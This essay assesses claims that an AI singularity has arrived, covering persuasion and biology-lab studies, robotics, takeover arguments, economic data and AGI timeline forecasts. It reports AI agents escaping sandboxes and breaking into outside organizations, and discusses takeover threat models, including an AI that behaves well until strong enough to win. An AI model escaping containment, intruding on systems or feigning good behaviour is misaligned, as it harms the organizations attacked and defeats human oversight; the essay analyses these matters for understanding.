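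The incident also complicates Marcus's argument that people can still switch AI off, because an off switch helps only if someone notices in time that they need it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It revealed on 30 July that Claude had got out of a test environment and broken into outside organizations.

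### People

An AI without access or permission can ask someone who has it. Persuasion could therefore get an AI past most of the other obstacles, and researchers have compared AI's persuasiveness with that of skilled people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared this change in ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics. AI moved opinions by about 13 points.

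| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This raised their score to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points behind the AI.

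AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, but false claims worked about as well as true ones. The study mostly shows that AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can type, not that it understands people better than a champion debater does.

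The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

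If an AI needs one person to do one thing today, it may not matter that the persuasive effect later wears off. But to keep a whole population on its side, it would have to keep talking to people, and most wouldn't chat with a stranger for 14 minutes unless someone paid them, as the researchers did. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that being persuasive doesn't give an AI access to the platforms where people talk. The companies and governments that control this access might gain more power from persuasive AI than the AI itself does.

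### Laboratories

Much of what people hope or fear from AI, such as new drugs and new weapons, requires work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI's advice can make up for a lack of laboratory experience. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no such experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the best AI models of the time, and 76 to have access to only the internet.

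Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The uncertainty range runs from success being about a quarter as likely with AI to 2.6 times as likely.

The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further through the steps of most tasks.

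Some of the difficulty came from the models' advice, which often included the wrong sequences or materials on a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle cells from a video than from text.

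The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it shows little about what a novice could do with today's models, which probably make fewer of these mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The trial also tested beginners, and an experienced biologist might get much more out of the same model.

Anthropic tried something closer to that in 2026, with expert biologists and its own laboratory. On 23 September, it announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

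The scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and narrowed the field to 20 candidates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. One agent noticed an unusual pattern of repeated DNA next to the gene for one of these enzymes.

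Ordinary search software might not have found it. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such software sorts genes by features people have specified beforehand, so it misses oddities nobody thought to list. Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA sequences directly.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher in Copenhagen, says his team had already found the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had spent four years on the work and had shared unpublished results with Claude. He told CNN he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thinks it more likely that the search had more human guidance than the company suggested. Anthropic says it didn't train the model on users' conversations. NDTV's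 *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that his material was used, and that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself.

If Mestre is right that the two findings match, the pattern is more likely to be real, but Claude deserves less credit for originality. Either way, no peer-reviewed journal has published the result, and nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Anthropic's scientists now have to find out with ordinary experiments, which could take years, although the agents' search took less than a day.

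Robots might eventually do such experiments. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told Scripps News that a robot would have to handle the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that "we aren't really close".

### Cars and robots

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied the same day to Musk's announcement of superintelligence. "We have superintelligence but we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", he wrote, quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while car companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training.

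El Cronista explains level 5 as driving without human help in all conditions and situations. Level 4 cars also drive themselves, but only in certain areas or conditions. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was selling more than 250,000 level 4 rides a week in April 2025, with nobody in the driver's seat. So AI can drive well enough to carry paying passengers in some cities, but it can't yet replace a human driver everywhere.

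One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That's true, since teenagers have spent years learning how objects and people move before they first drive. But AI models also learn a lot from text, images and video before anyone gives them a particular job. LeCun's comparison still suggests that people learn some new physical skills with much less practice than AI models do.

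In April 2024, LeCun said that an AI smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*. Learning to drive that quickly would be a good test of whether a general model is superintelligent, and a fairer one than the performance of cars that run on specialized software. Claude helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but nobody has reported giving it a car and 20 hours of lessons. LeCun's argument would be stronger if the same AI had attempted both tasks.

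General-purpose robots are further behind. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, the company planned to have employees remotely operate the robot for chores it hadn't learned. Moravec, whose hardware forecasts turned out roughly right, described the underlying problem in 1988. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

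One reason is that language models could learn from text that people had already written, while there is no similar record of how hard to grip a wet glass. Mistakes also have worse consequences than they do in a proof, where Claude can try another step. If a robot drops a glass, someone has to sweep up before it can try again, and a self-driving car that makes a mistake can kill someone.

These weaknesses are good evidence against Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived, at least if learning to drive counts as a cognitive task. They are weaker evidence that AI can't gain control of anything physical, because a company director can run a fleet of trucks without being able to drive one, and an AI with money could hire drivers too.

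### Does intelligence bring power?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six abilities that he argued would let an AI gain power: improving itself, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. An AI that was very good at one of them could use it to get what it lacked. For instance, an AI that could hack could steal computing power and money, then use the money to pay people to build things.

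Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine an AI called Sable, which escapes from its company, acquires money and gets people to work for it. They don't claim to know which route a real AI would take. They compare this to playing against the best chess program, when you can predict that you'll lose but not which moves it will make.

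The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with equal resources, but people currently own all the factories, bank accounts and power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people are already giving AI systems access to computers and money, and that a smarter AI can gain more resources as it goes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this view confuses intelligence with power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people became powerful through tools and institutions, while their brains have hardly changed for thousands of years. An AI trying to take over would therefore face people with their own AI tools, as well as police, banks and courts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give AI important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less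 important ones, and they expect much of people's work to consist of supervising it. They also recommend familiar precautions, such as giving each system only the access it needs and monitoring what it does.

The two views lead to different predictions:

| | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | smarter AI gets into more systems without permission | companies tighten security after each incident, and it mostly works |
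| Resources | AI turns one advantage into others, such as access into money | people and institutions keep control of money and equipment |
| Evidence against the view | much more capable models keep failing against competent defenders | agents repeatedly escape well-built sandboxes and keep what they gain |

The Hugging Face attack fits the first row of Bostrom's side, because the agents gained access that nobody had given them. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will be careful, because a leading AI company gave its agents a dangerous task in a sandbox that failed to contain them. But there is no sign the agents turned this access into money, equipment or a lasting foothold, and Bostrom's argument depends most on that step.

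Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. That prediction is still open after Hackenburg and colleagues' results, though it looks less safe than it did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that donating a small bonus to charity is a poor test, because people often give to charity anyway. A better test would be whether an AI could talk an employee into breaking a rule that could get them fired.

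Bostrom's view is harder to test in one important respect, because he warned that an AI planning to take over might behave well until it was strong enough to win. If so, the absence of any serious attempt would be only weak evidence that AI is safe, since an AI that was waiting would not have made one either. This worry is reasonable, but supporters of the theory then need to say what evidence, other than good behaviour, could prove them wrong.

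Tests on defended networks could provide some evidence. The AI Security Institute is building simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If new models break into these almost as easily as they broke into The Last Ones, ordinary security will look like a poor reason to expect people to stay in control. If their success rate stays near zero while they keep improving at other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a much stronger case.

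## Would a singularity show in the economy, and does it?

Economic statistics add up nearly everything that people and machines produce for sale, so an AI that was transforming most work should eventually show up in them. An economic singularity would be a period in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. At 2% a year an economy doubles in 35 years, while at 30% a year it doubles in less than three. Davidson used that second figure, applied to world output, as his threshold for explosive growth in a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

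Fast growth alone isn't enough. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, but the rate didn't keep climbing.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out how an approaching singularity would show up in economic data. The key number in his model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computers and software can replace workers. If it is above 1, cheap computers take over more and more of production, but if it is below 1, output depends mostly on workers because they are still scarce.

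Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical run of the model, in which the number of workers is constant, the elasticity is 1.25, and computers and software get 10% more productive every year. The rate of innovation never changes, but growth speeds up as computers earn a larger share of all income. A 10% improvement adds about half a percentage point to growth when computers earn 5% of income, and five points when they earn 50%. So an economic singularity doesn't need AI that improves itself.

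Nordhaus drew six predictions from the model. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes how they fared. The last column gives a rough assessment for 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | slowing | 2.2% a year since 2019, up from 1.5% |
| Wage growth speeds up | slowing | real hourly pay up 1.0% in a year |
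| Capital's share of income nears 100% | rising about half a point a year | probably still rising |
| Capital goods become very cheap | falling slowly, except for computers | mixed, with memory chips dearer |
| Capital grows faster than output | growing slower than output | unclear |
| Computers and software dominate the capital stock | rising, but over a century away | probably rising faster |

Four of the six trends were moving away from a singularity, and the other two were moving toward one far too slowly. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

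The productivity result has since improved. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the official figures for output per hour in American businesses outside farming. The 3.6% is an annualized rate, meaning the growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Productivity rose 2.1% over the past four quarters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is no faster than the average since late 2019, a period of better growth that began three years before ChatGPT came out. Productivity also grew faster between 2001 and 2007, at about 2.7% a year.

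Workers' share of income has attracted more attention. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. A second official series, which covers only businesses outside farming, puts labour's share at 53.0%, the lowest since it began in 1947. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* had given an even lower figure a few months before, so the agency has presumably revised the series. Changes of a few tenths of a point mean little.)

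Nordhaus's model predicts a falling labour share, but the share has been falling slowly for decades. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) puts it at about 58% in 1970, which means it has fallen by 0.15 points a year. At that rate, it would take more than 300 years to reach zero. Even at half a point a year, it would take a century. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute blames workers' weak bargaining position, and other common explanations include shrinking unions and globalization. All of these long predate language models.

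Wages fit Nordhaus's model less well. In his singularity, workers get a smaller share of the economy, but the economy grows so much faster that their pay growth speeds up too. Real hourly pay rose 1.0% over the past year, about half as fast as productivity.

Growth in total output looks more impressive. The American economy grew at an annualized 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But quarterly growth swings a lot. It was 0.1% in early 2025, 4% one quarter later and 0.2% at the end of that year, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Part of the recent growth also comes from building data centres, which counts towards output when the money is spent, whether or not the AI later proves useful.

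### Why copied workers could make growth explode

Economists often describe output with a formula like this one, where *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology:

*Y* = *A* · *K*^(1/3) · *L*^(2/3)

Doubling both *K* and *L* doubles output. Investors can buy more machines but can't increase the number of workers, and doubling *K* alone raises output by only 26%. In this model, rich countries keep growing mainly because technology improves.

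AI that could do any job would remove this limit, because investors could then buy labour too. Suppose an AI worker, including its chips, power and equipment, costs $100,000 and earns $50,000 a year after expenses. If its owners reinvest all of that, the number of AI workers grows exponentially, by 50% a year, even if the technology doesn't improve. Growth becomes faster than exponential if some of the AI workers do research that raises *A*. For instance, if their research cut the cost of the next worker to $50,000, the growth rate would rise to 100% a year. Davidson takes this loop seriously partly because a similar one, between population and ideas, operated for most of human history.

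Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns the argument into a model that anyone can run with their own assumptions. Investment buys computing power, which combines with better algorithms to produce AI that can automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes adjustment costs, so doubling the number of factories in one year costs more than doubling it over ten. It also makes new ideas harder to find as technology advances. Both features slow growth, but full automation still speeds it up enormously. The result depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to automate the last tasks, which nobody knows.

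### Why the slowest tasks could hold growth back

Amdahl's law applies to making products as well as to research. If a product takes ten hours of work and AI makes nine of them instant, the same staff can make at most ten times as much, even if everyone moves to the remaining hour of work.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy that needs many different tasks, none of which can fully replace another, so growth depends on the essential tasks that are hard to improve. Their model extends an idea from the economist William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did when the composer wrote it. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods, and a growing share of spending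 goes to goods and services whose production improves slowly.

About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Farms became so productive that they shrank to about 1% of the economy, so doubling their productivity again would add only about 1% to total output. If AI makes code nearly free, coding could also shrink to a small share of the economy, and further improvements in it would then add little to total output.

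Even if bottlenecks limit output to a tenfold increase, growth could still be extremely fast until output reaches that limit. Reaching it over 30 years would mean growth of 8% a year. Reaching it in just under nine years would mean 30% a year, which is explosive by Davidson's standard.

The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more work. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining work every year, the ceiling rises by about 11% a year, which is steady exponential growth. This ceiling disappears if AI takes over all of the remaining work by some date. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the last few per cent of tasks, such as nursing, plumbing and taking legal responsibility for a decision. Some of these tasks may stay human because customers want a person, even if a machine could do them.

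### Software is the best test so far

Programmers took up AI earlier than most other workers, so a large effect on output should appear in software first. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who began using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

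The gains shrank at each later stage. The number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Four large app marketplaces had somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still have to do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25.

That elasticity of 0.25 is far below the 1.25 in Nordhaus's simulation. In the standard formula for combining two inputs of equal weight, it means that unlimited AI effort, with human effort unchanged, would raise output by at most 26%. The measured 30% gain in releases is already about that large. The exact ceiling depends on the weights, but on these numbers, better coding agents alone would add little. For a larger gain, companies would have to change how people review, test and sell software, or let AI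 do those jobs too.

The study has some weaknesses. Developers may start using an agent just when they begin a big project, which would exaggerate the effect. Counting releases also misses tools that companies build for themselves, and one release can contain much more than another. App use may be a poor measure, since having more apps doesn't give people more time to use them.

Other software data support the same conclusion. According to *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI wrote an estimated 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but this raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Most of those data come from before autonomous agents were common. In *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), the AI lab Answer.AI found that software packages created after ChatGPT came out had 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those created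 in 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools, so the increase may well be part of an older trend.

If AI and workers complement each other as strongly as Demirer and colleagues estimate, plentiful AI should make workers scarcer and raise their share of income. But workers' share of national income is falling. Either AI is still too small a part of the economy to affect that share much, or AI can replace people more easily outside software.

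### Businesses and jobs

Most companies are at an earlier stage of adopting AI than software developers. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same US Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. A firm counts as a user whether AI runs its warehouse or drafts its emails, so firms already using AI could use it more without changing this share.

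McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Competition might partly explain why that share didn't rise, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, customers may get the savings as lower prices.

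The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs concerns young people. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier work used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans.

The main rival explanation is interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT and just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Companies that need to save money often stop hiring beginners first, and many beginners in exposed jobs were junior programmers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported in 2025 that the gap appears even when they compare workers within the same firm or leave out technology companies. This is good evidence against the idea that exposed workers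 simply worked for firms that were hit harder. It doesn't fully rule out the possibility that firms responded to higher rates by cutting junior programmers and keeping junior salespeople.

Whatever the cause, it hasn't produced mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. Automation would look like weak hiring combined with fast output growth, but a few months of that pattern could easily have other causes, and statisticians often revise job figures.

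### Where growth really is explosive

AI companies' own revenue is growing much faster than anything in the national accounts:

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualized revenue | $6 billion (2024), $20 billion (2025) | about $70 billion (September 2026) |
| Anthropic, annualized revenue | | over $65 billion (July 2026) |
| Nvidia, quarterly revenue | about $47 billion (mid-2025) | $96 billion (mid-2026) |
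| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $410 billion (2025) | $725 billion planned (2026) |

Axios attributed the latest OpenAI figure to unnamed sources, and Reuters attributed the Anthropic figure to a single source, so both are uncertain. Tom's Hardware reported the capital spending figure after the first quarter, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their spending plans.

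OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled each year. Revenue comes from paying customers, so it is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but it doesn't measure how much more those customers produce. Together the two AI companies take in about $135 billion a year, less than half a per cent of the American economy. An industry that small can triple without changing the national growth rate much.

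Capital spending is even weaker evidence, because it reflects what executives expect AI to earn. They could be wrong, as telephone companies were when they laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s.

The four companies' spending can't keep growing at this rate for long, either. Another six or seven years of 77% growth would bring it to more than the present output of the United States. Physical supplies will probably run short before the money does. Epoch AI's September ranking put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would a little more than double between 2024 and 2030, and said that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in rich countries. Companies can avoid some of that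 wait by putting gas turbines next to their data centres, but they also have to wait for the turbines.

Memory is another constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips, and three companies produce nearly all of it. One of them, Micron, has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory, so until new factories open, making more of it means making much less ordinary memory. Ordinary memory became sharply more expensive in late 2025 and early 2026. Nordhaus's test of capital prices requires the opposite, and the increase means that some of the extra capital spending has gone to higher prices rather than more computing.

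### How long can slow totals be excused?

People who think the singularity has begun can reasonably say that national statistics lag behind technology. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply most of the power in American factories until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when they rebuilt the factories around many small motors.

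Reorganizing can make productivity look worse at first. A company that spends a year retraining its staff to work with AI pays for their time, but statisticians don't count the training as output. The benefits appear later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Mismeasurement is a second excuse. If someone replaces a $2,000 legal consultation with a $20 chatbot subscription, measured spending falls by $1,980 even if the advice is just as good. Price estimates also affect measured growth. The latest figure for US third-quarter growth was 0.9 percentage points higher than the first estimate, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the revision largely to new data on software prices.

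A measurement error of one percentage point is large when growth is 3%, but it couldn't hide explosive growth. If the economy were growing 20% a year while statisticians measured 3%, true output would be more than twice the official figure after five years. People would notice that many extra houses, cars and hospital treatments. A claim that all the extra growth was in things without a market price would be hard to test, and it would no longer be about AI taking over the physical economy.

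Lags are a better excuse, but how long they can explain slow economic growth depends on the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, like earlier technologies, so slow growth could fit their view for a long time. Anyone who says that superintelligence has already arrived can't cite a lag for as long. Factory owners needed forty years partly because they had to work out for themselves how to use electricity, while a superintelligence should be able to tell a company how to reorganize. Owners would still need to trust the advice, get permits and build things, which could take several years but is unlikely to take forty.

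AI companies' revenue, if it keeps growing fast, gives a rough date by which the effects would be obvious in economic statistics. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled every year from its 2026 level, it would pass $3.6 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of the present American economy. If that spending paid for new goods and services, output would grow much faster, and if businesses funded it by cutting their wage bills, workers' share of income would fall by several percentage points a year instead of a fraction of a point.

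## What do present timelines say, and how are they built?

As of 2026, forecasts for human-level AI range from 2028 to after 2050. They differ partly because forecasters are predicting different events or making different assumptions about laws, wars and company decisions. But much of the spread is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

### The main forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts several milestones separately. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project defines AGI much more strictly, as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives the newest forecasts, which assume that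 AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and so leave out delays caused by governments or cautious companies. According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, Kokotajlo's median for AGI is November 2028, meaning that he thinks it is as likely as not to exist by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, from a survey of its expert panel in April and May. The survey counts a commercially available AI as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists and, if they do, a median year of 2050.

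The forecasting website Metaculus has two relevant questions. One is about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a set of tests that includes a text conversation, school mathematics and an old Atari game. The other is about "general" AI, which also needs enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions, so that forecast is partly about robots.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median or target | Spread |
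|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | as fast as technically feasible | November 2028 | 23% by end of 2027 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | the same | unclear | about mid-2033 | |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | as fast as technically feasible | before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats most professionals in every desk job | it happens before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
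| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | none | August 2028 | |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | "general" AI, with robotics | none | February 2033 | |
| AI Impacts survey, late 2023 | machines beat people at every task | science continues undisrupted | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| OpenAI | automated AI researcher | a company target | March 2028 | |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI does tasks that take a person weeks | the trend holds | 2027 | |

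In the last two rows, OpenAI sets itself a goal and Anthropic says where a trend leads if it continues, so neither row is really a forecast of AGI.

Some company leaders have named dates that are very close or already past. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's January 2025 prediction that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. He seems to have been wrong, since three months after his deadline the best AI scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3's games, all of which people can solve. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction testable and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

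### How much of the gap is real disagreement?

The same people can give very different dates when the event is defined differently. Metaculus's two medians are more than four years apart. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. Those events sound nearly the same, because an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the dates through, or that they pictured something different when they read "occupation".

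Kokotajlo's date is 21 years earlier than the panel's, and the definitions don't explain the gap. His AI has to match the very best experts, while the panel's only has to beat a strong professional, so on ability alone his event should come later. The panel also requires a commercial release, a reasonable price and recognition by most of its members, which could take a few years. Its forecast allows for regulation and other delays, which his leaves out. If these requirements added five years and the delays added another five, about 11 years of disagreement would remain.

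The gap is larger than it looks because the panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. There is an 80% chance that it does, and a 25% chance in that case that it arrives by 2039, so the overall chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20%. Without the condition, the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Both sides can also be compared on a clearly defined event, METR's 80% time horizon reaching eight hours, which the panel expected around 2030. While the survey was still running, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Getting from there to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, which would be complete by about the end of 2026 even at the slow long-run rate of 196 days per doubling. So the panel expected progress to slow sharply, and its forecast of about 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 had nearly been reached before the survey closed.

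Some people expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is a long way off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. He mainly disagrees with Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, about how well benchmarks reflect the ability to do real work, so another year of record scores would do little to settle their disagreement.

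Kokotajlo and Lifland are close colleagues who use the same model and the same definition, but their median forecasts for AGI in April were about four years apart. In the discussion of the update by Lifland and colleagues, a reader asked why the two weren't converging, and Lifland called the situation "somewhat concerning".

### Extending a trend

The simplest way to make a timeline is to extend a past trend. METR's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours in March 2026. Suppose that AI could do most research and programming once it could handle tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings (2^7 = 128). AI would then reach that point about seven doubling times after March 2026.

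| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | November 2027 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | June 2028 | April 2029 | March 2031 |

METR's November results fit the middle of the top row. If the horizon starts at Astra's 40 hours (one work week) in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 2,000 hours in May 2028.

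The calculation leaves out at least four things:

- **Reliability.** Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds seven to 15 months, as the second row shows, and many jobs need far better than 80%.
- **Real work.** Naam estimated that OpenAI's real research horizon was about 33 times shorter than benchmarks implied. Making up a factor of 33 takes five more doublings, or 20 months at four months each.
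- **A change of trend.** If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the 16-hour row ends in December 2027. If each takes 10% longer, it ends in May 2029.
- **The finish line.** Nobody knows that 2,000 hours is the right threshold. The two main forecasters behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario, chose 1.5 months and 10 years for a superhuman coder.

The choice of threshold alone can therefore shift the forecast by about two years at a four-month doubling time. Lifland and colleagues now say that uncertainty about the threshold is a huge weakness of the method, and that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon.

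### Modelling faster research

Their preferred replacement starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 2 means programmers work twice as fast. Because an uplift of 1 means no effect, Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's best guesses are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives an arrival date of May 2028.

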